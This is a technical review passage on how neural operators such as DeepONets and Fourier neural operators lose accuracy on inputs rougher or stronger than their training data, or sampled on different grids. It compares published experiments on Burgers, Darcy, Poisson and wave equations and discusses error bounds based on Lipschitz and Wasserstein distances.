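The table's errors at $\tau=25$, 20.1% for Prob-DeepONet and 13.0% for the two-step model, should match the ordinary test errors but are far higher. On 500 new states from the training rule, the mean errors were 1.7% and 1.6%. Even the worst single errors were only 9.6% and 5.7%, so something besides $\tau$ must differ between the two sets of tests. At $\tau=400$, Prob-DeepONet's error is 177 times its ordinary test error but only 15 times the table's error at $\tau=25$. For the two-step model, the factors are 43 and 5. The smaller factors are safer because they compare tests from the same set.

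Because the factor $25^2$ is held constant, the starting states at $\tau=400$ are also 64 times smaller than in training, and diffusion then removes most of their fine structure. A calculation that ignores the nonlinear term suggests that a typical true solution at $\tau=400$ is about 200 times smaller than one at $\tau=25$. An absolute error equal to 1.6% of a typical training solution would then exceed 300% of the true solution, so Prob-DeepONet could have reached its 294% error without any increase in absolute error.

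The grid is also too coarse for the roughest test inputs. The models receive the starting state at 101 points, 0.01 apart. At $\tau=400$ the correlation between neighbouring points is only 0.09, so the sampled values leave out most of the variation between points.

At the other end, the errors rise again even though the inputs are smoother. These inputs are much larger, and at $\tau=5$ their typical slope is about 5.4, compared with 2.5 in training. Under Burgers' equation, a steeper state forms a sharp front sooner, which makes the solution harder to predict. The table therefore shows how badly both models can fail on inputs that don't follow their training rule, but not how much of the failure comes from roughness.

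### Tests that hold the variance constant

Nie and colleagues' reaction–diffusion experiment is cleaner. The input is a source $u(x)$ in the equation

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial t}=0.01\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x^2}+0.01\,s^2+u(x),$$

and its squared-exponential covariance has variance 1 at every point, whatever the length scale $l$. Shortening $l$ from its training value of 0.2 still increases the variation within each input, but by at most about a third in size. The models trained on 1,000 sources.

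| $l$ | Prob-DeepONet error | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.49% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 0.44% | 0.32% |
| 0.25 | 0.54% | 0.30% |
| 0.18 | 0.71% | 0.27% |
| 0.15 | 2.9% | 0.53% |
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.03 | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.2% |
| 0.005 | 44.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.002 | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| 0.001 | 109.6% | 33.1% |

The bottom rows are unreliable. The grid has 100 points, about 0.01 apart, so at both $l=0.002$ and $l=0.001$ the values at neighbouring points are practically independent. The two settings therefore produce statistically identical inputs, yet Prob-DeepONet's error is 17% in one row and 110% in the other. The difference must be due to chance, perhaps because each row is based on few examples. The trend is clearer down to $l=0.01$, with errors below 1% near the training value and 12% to 19% on very rough sources.

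The errors start to climb between $l=0.18$ and $l=0.1$, and *φ-DeepONet* reports a similar threshold for a different model and equation. The model in that paper predicts a steady state, such as temperature, in a rod made of two materials whose conductivities differ by a factor of 50. It was trained on forcings with mean 1, variance 1 and $l=0.2$. Its predictions stayed reasonably accurate down to about $l=0.15$, then quickly got worse. The same happened for a rod with five materials. The paper shows example predictions but doesn't give average errors for each setting.

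We would expect a sharp threshold with the squared-exponential covariance because its spectrum falls steeply. On a long domain, reducing $l$ from 0.2 to 0.15 multiplies the variance at four waves per unit length by about 190, and reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies that variance by about 6,500.

The model remained stable at every length scale when the mean of the forcing rose, but this is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar modes. A new mean changes only the constant part of the input, which already varied during training. At $l=0.2$, the average of a forcing over the rod has a standard deviation of about 0.65.

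Nie and colleagues also tested a clearly nonlinear map at constant variance, using Darcy's equation to map the permeability of porous ground to the pressure of the fluid in it. The permeability was the exponential of a Gaussian field with variance 1. The two-step model was trained on 16,000 examples at $l=0.25$ and had an ordinary test error of 1.8%. Its error was between 4% and 11% on rougher fields with $l$ from 0.06 to 0.14, and stayed below 2% on smoother fields with $l$ from 0.34 to 1.10.

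### Is the loss one-sided?

Most of these results suggest that smoother test inputs do little harm to accuracy. *φ-DeepONet* leaves them out on the grounds that they make the problem artificially easy. Winovich, Daneker and colleagues (2025), in *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations*, tested length scales both below and above the training range on five two-dimensional problems. They trained DeepONets on 4,500 functions from each of four length scales from 0.20 to 0.30. The table gives the mean relative L2 error in per cent, with the training scales in the middle four columns.

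| Problem | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, square, zero boundary values | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Poisson, square, varying boundary values | 28.3 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| Poisson, circle, varying boundary values | 12.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
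| Nonlinear Poisson | 13.2 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Diffusion–reaction | 17.1 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In every row, the error falls as the length scale increases. Shortening the length scale by a third, from 0.200 to 0.133, multiplies the error by between 3.8 and 7.5, while increasing it beyond 0.300 lowers the error slightly. Even within the training range, the error is two to five times higher at 0.200 than at 0.300. Rougher inputs are therefore harder for these models even when the training data covers them, so the mismatch between training and test inputs can't explain all the accuracy lost at the shortest scales.

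Shortening the length scale also makes the forcing stronger. Winovich and colleagues drew random solutions and differentiated them to get the matching forcings without a numerical solver. The solutions have the same typical size at every length scale $l$, but the forcing in the Poisson equation is a second derivative, so its typical size is proportional to $1/l^2$. It is 2.25 times as strong at $l = 0.133$ as at $l = 0.200$.

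The mean squared error contradicts the one-sided pattern in two problems. Between 0.300 and 0.333, it roughly tripled for the Poisson problem on the square with varying boundary values and for the nonlinear Poisson problem, while the mean absolute error and the relative error fell. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the likely cause is a few bad predictions on the smoother inputs.

*Inverse Born series based neural operators* extends the comparison to inverse problems, where the random field is the model's output. One model recovers an object from the waves it scatters, and the other recovers the electrical conductivity inside a body from measurements at its boundary (the Calderón problem). Both were trained on 400 Matérn fields with $\nu=1.5$ and correlation length $\ell=0.3$.

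| Test fields | Scattering error | Calderón error |
|---|---|---|
| Like training | 28.9% | 42.8% |
| Rougher: $\nu=0.5$, $\ell=0.1$ | 64.3% | – |
| Rougher: $\nu=0.5$ only | – | 54.3% |
| Smoother: $\nu=2.5$, $\ell=0.6$ | 21.9% | – |
| Smoother: $\ell=0.8$ only | – | 35.0% |
| Three times the contrast | 28.3% | – |
| Twice the strength | – | 42.5% |
| Sharp-edged inclusions, moderate contrast | – | 50.2% |
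| Sharp-edged inclusions, 100:1 contrast | – | 92.1% |

The Calderón tests change $\nu$ and $\ell$ separately, and each change moves the error in the expected direction. The sharp-edged inclusions also fit this pattern, since in two dimensions their spectrum falls as fast as that of a Matérn field with $\nu=0.5$, and the model's errors on the two are similar. The model put the inclusions in roughly the right places but blurred their edges.

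Part of this loss would probably remain after training on rough fields. Measurements at a boundary or far from an object contain little information about fine detail, so even a model trained on similar fields cannot reliably recover much of it. With $\ell=0.8$, relative error improved but two measures of image quality fell very slightly, so the gain from smoothness depends slightly on the metric.

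For linear maps, the weighted sum of gain errors shows why accuracy should fall mostly on rougher inputs, not smoother ones. If the input modes vary independently, the expected squared error can grow by at most the largest factor by which any mode's variance grows. For the earlier field with variance 1 and $l=0.2$, the average of an input over the unit interval has a variance of 0.42. A smoother field with the same variance can raise this to at most 1, and the variances of higher modes grow by a smaller factor or shrink, so the error can grow by a factor of at most about 2.4. Rougher fields have no comparable limit, as the factor of 6,500 shows.

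This reasoning holds only if the total variance stays the same and the training inputs have plenty of energy in their low modes. The variance changes in the Burgers tests at $\tau=5$ and $\tau=8$, so they are poor evidence that smoothness itself harms accuracy.

Prob-DeepONet on Darcy's equation had errors of 69% to 84% on every field smoother than the training fields, which looks like a stronger exception, but smoothness is probably not the cause. Its ordinary test error was 3.5% at the training length scale of $l=0.25$, compared with 41% at $l=0.22$ and 84% at $l=0.29$. Such small changes in length scale are unlikely to cause jumps that large. A difference in how the data were prepared for the tests, or some other instability in this model, is more plausible.

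### What does fluctuation strength do by itself?

If the true operator $G$ and the model $M$ are both linear, multiplying an input $f$ by a constant $c$ changes nothing in the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert M(cf)-G(cf)\rVert}{\lVert G(cf)\rVert}=\frac{|c|\,\lVert Mf-Gf\rVert}{|c|\,\lVert Gf\rVert}=\frac{\lVert Mf-Gf\rVert}{\lVert Gf\rVert}.$$

In Dong and Cheng's error identity for the Poisson equation, moving energy from one mode to another changes the identity's weights, so the relative error generally changes. Doubling the whole forcing leaves the relative error unchanged.

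This no longer holds if a linear model also adds the same function $b$ to every prediction. The size of this offset relative to the true output is $\lVert b\rVert/(|c|\,\lVert Gf\rVert)$, which is large for weak inputs and small for strong ones. Even a small offset would look like a serious failure on the weak starting states at $\tau=400$.

Nonlinear activations can also cause errors when the true map is linear. A tanh unit saturates, so doubling the input may not double the output. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor.

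When the true map is nonlinear, its output is generally not proportional to the size of the input. Suppose the true response to an input of size $c$ is $c+0.1c^2$ and the model has learned only the linear part. Its relative error is 1% at $c=0.1$, 9% at $c=1$ and 23% at $c=3$.

Few experiments vary strength while holding roughness constant. The two inverse problems each include one such test, and neither shows a loss of accuracy. Tripling the contrast of the scattering objects changed the error from 28.9% to 28.3%, and doubling the strength of the Gaussian field behind the conductivities changed it from 42.8% to 42.5%. Both maps are nonlinear, but their linear leading term probably dominates at such low contrast. The tests are also insensitive because the errors are large even without the shift. An extra, independent error of 10% would raise the scattering error only to 30.6%.

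The Schrödinger equation gives a very different answer. Shikhman (2026), in *Forcing and Diagnosing Failure Modes of Fourier Neural Operators*, trained FNOs on a nonlinear version of it,

$$i\,u_t+u_{xx}+\kappa|u|^2u=0,$$

and then raised $\kappa$ well above its training range. The error rose about 3.9-fold, from an ordinary level of roughly 3%. Although the starting states did not change, this is close to a test of fluctuation strength. If $u$ solves the equation for some $\kappa$, then $2u$ solves it for $\kappa/4$, so quadrupling $\kappa$ affects the solution in the same way as doubling the starting state, apart from a factor of two in its size. The tests are not quite equivalent for the network, since it also receives $\kappa$ as an input. Having that information did not prevent the failure.

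### Stress tests of FNOs on five equations

Shikhman trained 200 FNOs for each of five equations, keeping 16 Fourier modes in each dimension. The table shows how many times larger the error became under each change, averaged over the 200 networks. Each factor is the worst error across a test's settings divided by the ordinary error, so it overstates the typical loss.

| Equation | Changed inputs or parameters | Finer grid | Small input noise | Repeated use over a longer time |
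|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger | Stronger nonlinearity: 3.9 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| Poisson | Rougher coefficient: 1.97; unfamiliar boundary values: over 10 in the worst cases | Around 10 | 11.1 | – |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | Lower viscosity: 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 3.5 |
| Black–Scholes (option prices) | Higher volatility: 2.13; payoff with a jump: over 6 | 2.25 | 0.96 | – |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic waves) | – | – | 0.96 | 1.60 |

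In the Poisson test, the rougher input is the material coefficient $a(x)$ in $-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)=f$. The solution depends nonlinearly on $a$ but linearly on the forcing $f$. Doubling an error that starts below 1% is a modest loss of accuracy. It is unclear whether roughness was the only change, because Shikhman's text describes more rapidly varying coefficients while a figure caption refers to "coefficient scaling".

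The Black–Scholes equation gives a clearer example of a change in roughness. Its input is an option's payoff at expiry as a function of the asset's price. An ordinary call option has a payoff with a kink, whose spectrum falls as $k^{-4}$. The test used a digital option, which pays a fixed amount above a threshold price and nothing below it, so its payoff has a jump and its spectrum falls only as $k^{-2}$. Training included some payoffs with jumps, but far fewer than smooth ones. The error rose more than sixfold in the test. Missing high modes alone should have a limited effect, because the equation is linear and smooths its input. The digital payoff also differs from a call in size and overall shape, and a nonlinear network can be sensitive to both.

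Adding a small amount of random noise makes an input rougher without changing its broad shape. Noise of a few per cent hardly affected the error for four of the equations, but for the Poisson equation the error rose 11-fold in the worst cases. The true Poisson solution barely responds to small noise in the forcing, so that rise must come mostly from the network's response to the noise.

In the finer-grid tests, Shikhman interpolated the same inputs onto a grid with twice as many points in each direction. This adds no roughness, so these tests do not measure the effect of rougher inputs. For Schrödinger and Navier–Stokes, the additional error was concentrated at wavenumbers that the training grid could not represent. These wavenumbers carry little of the solution's energy, so the overall error rose by only 1% of its ordinary value for Schrödinger and 4% for Navier–Stokes.

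Low energy at high wavenumbers may also explain why lowering the viscosity had only a mild effect on the error. Shikhman reduced the viscosity by about a factor of three, which lets finer eddies survive, but the large eddies still dominate the relative error. When the networks instead predicted five times as far ahead, by repeatedly using their own output as the next input, the error grew 3.5-fold and they placed many vortices incorrectly.

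## How does the model's architecture change the failure?

An FNO and a DeepONet trained on the same smooth inputs can make different errors on rougher ones. The FNO has separate weights for each low wavenumber, so a mode absent from training can pass through weights that training never adjusted. The DeepONet has no weights tied to a wavenumber, but it can only predict combinations of the same few output functions.

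### An unfamiliar mode in a Fourier layer

In the Fourier layer described earlier, the matrices $R_k$ act only on modes up to the cut-off $k_{\max}$, while $W$ acts on all modes alike. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) describes the same design, which is still standard. Suppose that the step before the first Fourier layer is linear, so that it creates no new wavenumbers. Apart from the constant mode, which also receives the bias, the activation's input in mode $k$ is

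$$\begin{cases}(W+R_k)\,\hat v(k), & k\le k_{\max},\\ W\,\hat v(k), & k>k_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

The loss depends on the first layer's $R_k$ only through the product $R_k\hat v(k)$, so the gradient for $R_k$ is proportional to $\hat v(k)$. If mode $k$ is weak in the training inputs, gradient descent fits $R_k$ slowly, as in the Poisson study. If the mode is absent from every training input, the gradient is zero and $R_k$ keeps its random initial value.

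| Mode in the first layer | Factor before the activation | What training did to the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Present in training, retained | $W+R_k$ | Fitted both parts |
| Absent from training, retained | $W+R_k$ | Fitted $W$ to other modes and left $R_k$ random |
| Absent from training, above the cut-off | $W$ | Fitted $W$ to other modes |

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would gradually remove the random part. *Incremental Spatial and Spectral Learning of Neural Operators for Solving Large-Scale PDEs* (2022) compared FNOs with and without it. With weight decay, the weights settled early and were smaller at higher wavenumbers. Without it, the weights kept growing at all wavenumbers and could become large even at high ones.

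The activation then mixes the modes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Discretization-Invariance?* by expanding the activation as a power series. The squared term multiplies each wave by itself and by every other wave. If the input contains waves with 18 and 20 cycles, squaring their sum produces a constant and waves with 2, 36, 38 and 40 cycles. An unfamiliar mode can therefore cause errors at low wavenumbers that the network otherwise handles well.

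Mixing also gives the later layers' high-wavenumber matrices a training signal, even if all training inputs are smooth. But these matrices are trained only on by-products of low modes, and that training may help little when the input itself contains a high mode.

The cut-off doesn't strictly limit the output either. On Burgers' equation, Gao and colleagues' FNO reproduced some detail above its cut-off when they tested it on its training grid. Still, *LOGLO-FNO* (2025) argues that discarding high modes biases the model towards ignoring fine detail, which matters little when the data are mostly low-frequency. In *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) warn that retaining too few modes makes predictions too smooth, while retaining too many means the activations can produce waves that the grid cannot represent.

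### An unfamiliar mode in a DeepONet

The first layer of a DeepONet's branch network multiplies the vector of sensor values $s$ by a matrix $A$. For each training example, the gradient with respect to $A$ is a column vector times $s^\top$. Under plain gradient descent, $A$'s response to any pattern perpendicular to all the training inputs therefore stays at its initial value. A sine wave that was absent from training is such a pattern if the sensors are evenly spaced and the training inputs contain only other sine modes that the sensors can resolve. Adam rescales each weight separately and may change the response, but the training data contain no information about the correct value.

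The untrained response produces wrong coefficients, but the prediction is still a weighted sum of the trunk functions. If these functions are smooth, the prediction is smooth too, however jagged the input. This limits both what the errors can look like and how accurate the prediction can be. For example, if 80% of the true solution's energy lies outside the span of the trunk functions, even the best coefficients leave a relative error of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 89%.

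*Mode-Decomposition in DeepONets* (Taraz, 2025) splits the error on inputs from the training distribution into a part from the trunk functions and a part from the coefficients. In most of the examples, the trunk functions could represent the solutions well, and nearly all of the error came from the coefficients. Rougher inputs can increase both errors, because the true solutions may also fall outside the span of the trunk functions.

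*Operator Learning for Consolidation* (2025) tested a DeepONet that models water pressure in compressed soil. Like the DeepONets in the earlier tests, it made larger errors when the correlation length of the test inputs fell below the training value of 0.5. The test used only ten functions at each length.

### A wave equation with two kinds of shift

Xie and Luo compared the two architectures on waves travelling through a material whose properties vary from place to place:

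$$u_{tt}=\partial_x\big(c(x)^2u_x\big),\qquad u(0,t)=u(1,t)=0.$$

The models take the starting displacement $u_0$ and the wave speed $c$ and predict the displacement at a fixed later time $T$. The wave starts at rest, $u_0$ is a random sum of sines $\sin(\pi kx)$ up to a highest mode, and $c$ is 1 plus a random sum of waves. One test raised the highest mode above the training limit, and another changed the smoothness of $c$.

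The FNO had four layers with 64 channels each and 16 retained modes. Xie and Luo also trained versions with 8 and 32 retained modes. They used 128 grid points, a single random seed and no weight decay. The table gives the FNO's mean relative L2 errors.

| Retained modes | Like training | Higher-frequency starting states | Changed smoothness of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.7% | 129.8% | 5.9% |
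| 16 | 19.9% | 135.6% | 5.9% |
| 32 | 23.9% | 146.7% | 6.0% |

On the higher-frequency starting states, all three versions did worse than a model that always returns zero. The in-distribution error was about 20%, which is low only compared with the error on those states. The DeepONet had a higher error than the FNO on in-distribution tests but lost less accuracy on the higher-frequency states. Xie and Luo show the DeepONet's errors only in graphs.

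When the smoothness of the wave speed changed, the error was less than a third of the in-distribution error, so this test set must have been easier in some way. Xie and Luo sort the speed fields into smooth, medium and rough ones but don't specify which kind the test used, so the result is weak evidence that rough coefficients are harmless.

There is a physical reason to expect the two inputs to behave differently. A wave much longer than the variations in $c$ responds mainly to an average of them, so fine detail in $c$ has little effect on it. Fine detail in the starting state, however, does not fade. If $c$ is constant, a starting state $\sin(\pi kx)$ becomes

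$$\cos(\pi kcT)\,\sin(\pi kx)$$

at time $T$. With $cT=0.3$, the correct gains for modes 1 to 6 are 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.81, 0 and 0.81. The gains don't shrink as $k$ increases, and they change so much from mode to mode that a model can't guess the next one by smoothly continuing the last few. In the Poisson equation, by contrast, the gains fall steadily towards zero.

### Is the architecture or the data to blame?

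Xie and Luo attribute the FNO's failure mainly to its architecture. Their main evidence is that retaining more modes increased the error, and they take this to rule out a lack of capacity as the cause. A simpler explanation is that the added matrices had little relevant training data, so they could multiply unfamiliar modes by nearly arbitrary factors. Xie and Luo acknowledge that extra modes need not help when the training data doesn't constrain them.

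The error sizes fit this explanation. If a prediction is uncorrelated with the true solution and $r$ times as large, its relative error is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The three errors in the table would correspond to predictions about 0.83, 0.92 and 1.07 times the size of the true solution. On this reading, the version with 32 modes has learned no less about the high frequencies than the one with 8, and its error is larger because its wrong output is larger.

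In this experiment, though, the high-wavenumber matrices probably received some training. The FNO's Fourier transform treats the interval as periodic, and $\sin(\pi x)$ repeated periodically has a kink at each end, so it contains a little of every wavenumber, with an amplitude of about 0.003 at ten full waves. The speed field $c$ also supplies some energy at high wavenumbers. The resulting training signal was weak, and most of it was unrelated to high-frequency starting states.

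The comparison between 8, 16 and 32 modes is also less informative than it looks. The in-distribution error also rose at 32 modes, and the ratio between the two errors was 6.3, 6.8 and 6.1, with no steady trend. With one seed, a rise from 130% to 136% could easily be chance. Xie and Luo don't give the highest mode in either the training or the test states. If even the test states had fewer than eight full waves, all three versions kept the relevant modes, and the extra ones could hardly have helped.

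The strongest evidence that architecture matters is that the two models made different errors after training on the same data. The FNO's errors spread over many middle and high modes, while the DeepONet's were more even. But the models also differed in size and activation function. Some spreading is also natural in this problem, because a varying wave speed transfers energy between modes in the true solution. A DeepONet with smooth trunk functions may get a lower error than the FNO only because it leaves out the high-frequency part instead of predicting it wrongly.

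Training both models on starting states that include the high modes would help to show whether the data or the architecture causes the failure. If the FNO then predicts those modes accurately, its architecture can represent them and the original data were the problem. A similar test gave that result for the reaction–diffusion solver described at the beginning. A second experiment would be to add weight decay, or set the barely trained matrices to zero, and check whether the error falls towards 100%. For now, missing data better explain why the FNO fails, and the architecture helps to explain the form of its errors.

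### Coupling between modes depends on the training inputs

An FNO can also lose accuracy when no mode is missing. *KANO* (2025), which proposes a rival design called the Kolmogorov–Arnold neural operator, gives a reason. Multiplying the input $f(x)$ by $x^2$, for example, transfers energy from every mode to every other mode, in proportions that are the same for all inputs. An FNO's matrices $R_k$ and $W$ cannot transfer energy between modes, so the activation has to do it.

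Let $z(x)$ be the activation's input and $g(x)=\sigma'(z(x))$ the slope of the activation $\sigma$ at each point. If we add a small amount of mode $k'$ to the layer's input, the output in mode $k$ changes by that amount times

$$\hat g(k-k')\,(W+R_{k'}).$$

The coupling between two different modes comes entirely from $\hat g$, and $g$ depends on the current input. Training can make the coupling right for the training inputs, but the coupling changes when the inputs do. If the network keeps $g$ nearly constant, the coupling no longer depends on the input, but it also nearly vanishes. The paper extends the argument to deep FNOs. It claims only that the coupling FNOs learn depends on the inputs, not that FNOs cannot couple modes.

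The argument is weaker when the network also receives the position $x$ as an input, an option that Gao and colleagues mention. For small $\epsilon$,

$$\sigma(x+\epsilon f)\approx\sigma(x)+\epsilon\,\sigma'(x)\,f,$$

and the last term multiplies $f$ by a function of position that is the same for every $f$. The derivation in *KANO* has no such input.

The paper tests the argument on three operators that depend on position. The FNOs had two layers and no cut-off. They were trained on 2,000 functions, which were products of sines, sums of a sine and a cosine, or chirps (waves that oscillate faster towards the edges). The tests used localised functions, such as short wave packets and pulses.

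| Operator | FNO, familiar functions | FNO, unfamiliar functions | KANO, familiar functions | KANO, unfamiliar functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2f-f''$ | 0.064% | 0.99% | 0.010% | 0.014% |
| $xf'+f''$ | 0.106% | 0.87% | 0.006% | 0.007% |
| $f^3+xf'+f''$ | 0.114% | 0.81% | 0.007% | 0.007% |

The FNO's error grew by a factor of 7 to 16. As the test functions changed gradually from a familiar type to an unfamiliar one, the error rose slowly at first and steeply near the end. Missing modes are an unlikely cause, because the fastest chirps already reached the highest wavenumber on the grid. The unfamiliar functions combined the modes differently, and under the coupling argument, this kind of change should increase the error.

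A model can have an error below 1% and still have a serious fault in the coupling. For a wave with 20 cycles across the domain, $f''$ is 400 times as large as $f$, while $x^2$ is typically about 4. The term $x^2f$ then makes up only about 1% of the output, so a model could miss it completely and still have a low error.

The comparison favours KANO because its layers can multiply by functions of both position and wavenumber, which these operators require. A version that replaced KANO's trainable activation functions with ordinary small networks also held up well, with errors that only about doubled. KANO's advantage on unfamiliar functions therefore comes mainly from the form of its layers.

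In a second test, the models learned the motion of a quantum particle from the first 10 time steps and then predicted another 90. The FNO's final infidelity, a measure of the difference between the predicted and true states, was 0.015, compared with 0.000006 for KANO. Small errors also build up over repeated steps, so changed inputs are not the only possible cause of the error.

### Roughness and resolution

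Rougher inputs often need a finer grid, but changing the grid can itself cause errors. A grid with $r$ points per unit length can represent waves with up to $r/2$ cycles per unit length. Aliasing makes waves above this limit appear as waves of lower frequency.

Aliasing can happen inside an FNO even if the input is well resolved. Squaring a wave with 20 cycles produces one with 40, which appears as 24 on a 64-point grid. If the next layer retains mode 24, it multiplies this false wave by $R_{24}$, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. On a 128-point grid the wave stays at 40, so the same weights compute something different.

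Gao and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy the discretisation mismatch error. For a trained model $M$ and one input function $a$, sampled on grids with $N$ and $N'$ points, it is

$$\big\lVert M(a|_{N})-M(a|_{N'})\big\rVert .$$

Both terms use the same input function, so its roughness is unchanged. Models were trained on two-dimensional fluid flow on a 64 by 64 grid and tested on the same flows at four resolutions. The table gives mean errors over ten runs.

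| Test grid | FNO | FNO with anti-aliasing, two versions | CNO with interpolation | CROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 9.45% | 39.7%, 42.1% | 7.69% | 0.54% |
| 64 × 64 (training) | 0.58% | 0.61%, 0.61% | 1.98% | 0.54% |
| 128 × 128 | 3.35% | 6.18%, 7.40% | 2.95% | 0.54% |
| 256 × 256 | 4.65% | 6.91%, 6.95% | 4.17% | 0.54% |

CROP, the paper's own method, converts every input to a fixed set of low modes on a fixed grid, applies a model there and converts the result back. Its error stayed constant across grids, which suggests that the finer ones added almost no important detail. The FNO's higher errors therefore came from the change of grid, and they were large even at low wavenumbers. Activations designed to prevent aliasing did not help, so aliasing in the activations cannot be the whole explanation.

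In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) varied roughness and resolution separately to tell their effects apart. For Darcy's equation, they first removed all modes above 8 from the data and varied the grid from 16 to 128 points per side. They then kept the grid at 128 points and varied the highest mode from 8 to 64. The FNOs made errors in both experiments, often adding energy at high wavenumbers where the true solution had none.

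These errors are easy to see in a spectrum, but they may contribute little to the overall error. When Sakarvadia and colleagues changed the grid and the detail together, the total loss hardly varied across resolutions for Darcy's equation, but varied about twofold for Burgers' equation and tenfold for fluid flow. For the second experiment, they describe filtering all the data, which suggests that they filtered the solutions as well as the inputs. If so, each filter setting also changed the map that the model had to learn.

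After training on a 16-point grid, CROP fitted the low modes well but the higher ones poorly. A fixed internal grid can remove the mismatch error, but it can't supply detail that was missing from the training data.

Duruisseaux and colleagues blame many of the negative results about FNOs on poor tuning, especially of the number of retained modes. Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned their models with a grid search, but the best number of modes at one resolution may not be the best at a finer one, so the search doesn't fully rule out poor tuning.

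No architecture can guarantee accuracy on a finer output grid without further assumptions. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, construct simple linear operators that agree at every training grid point but differ between them. One example is enough to learn such an operator perfectly on the training grid. If the test grid has $m$ times as many points and the inputs have absolute values between $a$ and 1, however, any learning method can have an expected squared error of at least

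$$\frac{a^2}{4}\left(1-\frac1m\right),$$

however many examples it sees. The guarantee becomes possible if both the true and the predicted outputs are smooth enough to limit how much they vary between grid points. Heinlein and Taraz found almost no loss in such a case. Their DeepONet had an error of 23.8% at the training points and 24.0% on a finer output grid.

The wave experiment used 128 grid points throughout, so a change of grid cannot explain the FNO's failure. Aliasing could still have contributed, because higher-frequency starting states can make the activations produce frequencies too high for the grid to represent. Retraining the FNO on a finer grid, with the same starting states and retained modes, would show how much of the error comes from aliasing.

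## When can a model trained on smooth inputs still work on rough ones?

A model trained only on smooth inputs can become accurate on rough ones as its training set grows, if the operator damps high modes strongly enough. The standard guarantee for shifted inputs does not reflect this damping, since it depends only on a single number describing the operator and on how far apart the training and test inputs are.

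### The standard guarantee

Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, give the guarantee in a simple form. Let $G^*$ be the true operator, $G$ the model, $\mu$ the training rule and $\mu'$ the test rule. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu'}\lVert G(f)-G^*(f)\rVert\le\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\lVert G(f)-G^*(f)\rVert+\big(\mathrm{Lip}(G)+\mathrm{Lip}(G^*)\big)\,W_1(\mu,\mu').$$

The first term on the right is the in-distribution error. The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(G)$ is the largest possible value of $\lVert G(f)-G(f')\rVert/\lVert f-f'\rVert$, or the most that $G$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far apart the two sampling rules are. It is the smallest average distance between partners when every input from $\mu$ is paired with one from $\mu'$.

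The proof compares the errors at two inputs, $f$ and $f'$. The model's outputs differ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(G)\lVert f-f'\rVert$ and the true outputs by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(G^*)\lVert f-f'\rVert$, so the errors differ by at most the sum of the two. Averaging over a pairing of training and test inputs gives a bound, and the best pairing gives the smallest one. The same argument works for root-mean-square errors, with the root-mean-square distance $W_2$ in place of $W_1$.

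The worked example of the Poisson equation with 100 modes shows how loose this bound can be. The model trained on inputs with variance $k^{-4}$; suppose the test inputs have variance $k^{-2}$. For two Gaussian rules with independent coefficients in the same modes,

$$W_2^2=\sum_k(\sigma_k-\sigma_k')^2,$$

which here gives $W_2=0.56$. The Lipschitz constants of the model and the true operator are both 1, the gain of mode 1. The second term of the bound is then 1.12, while the true solution has a root-mean-square size of 1.01. So the guarantee allows a relative error of 111%, worse than always predicting zero. The actual error is 0.41%.

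More training data cannot reduce the second term much, because $W_2$ depends only on the two sampling rules. The distance is also symmetric, so a shift to smoother inputs adds the same penalty as the reverse shift to rougher ones. Guerra and colleagues note that the bound does not distinguish a trained model from an arbitrary one. They use the bound to choose training rules, because comparing candidates matters more for that purpose than the exact size of the error.

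*Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation* (Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this type for waves with a single frequency. The models map the wave speed at each point of a medium to the pressure field. The bound adds a term for the finite number of training examples and multiplies everything, including the training error, by a product of Lipschitz constants. For a standard neural operator, the model's part of this product can grow exponentially with depth. If each linear step can double a distance and the activations do not shrink it, a network with four hidden layers, and so five linear steps, contributes a factor of $2^5=32$.

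The finite-sample term shrinks very slowly as training data is added. For training inputs that resemble a Brownian sheet (a two-dimensional relative of Brownian motion), increasing the training set from a thousand to a million examples reduces the term by roughly 30% at best. Lara Benitez and colleagues also proposed a network that skips layers at random during training. With suitable skipping probabilities, its Lipschitz factor stays bounded at any depth, and it had the lowest error in all ten of their shifted tests. They caution that their estimates of the Lipschitz constants are not tight and do not fully explain this result.

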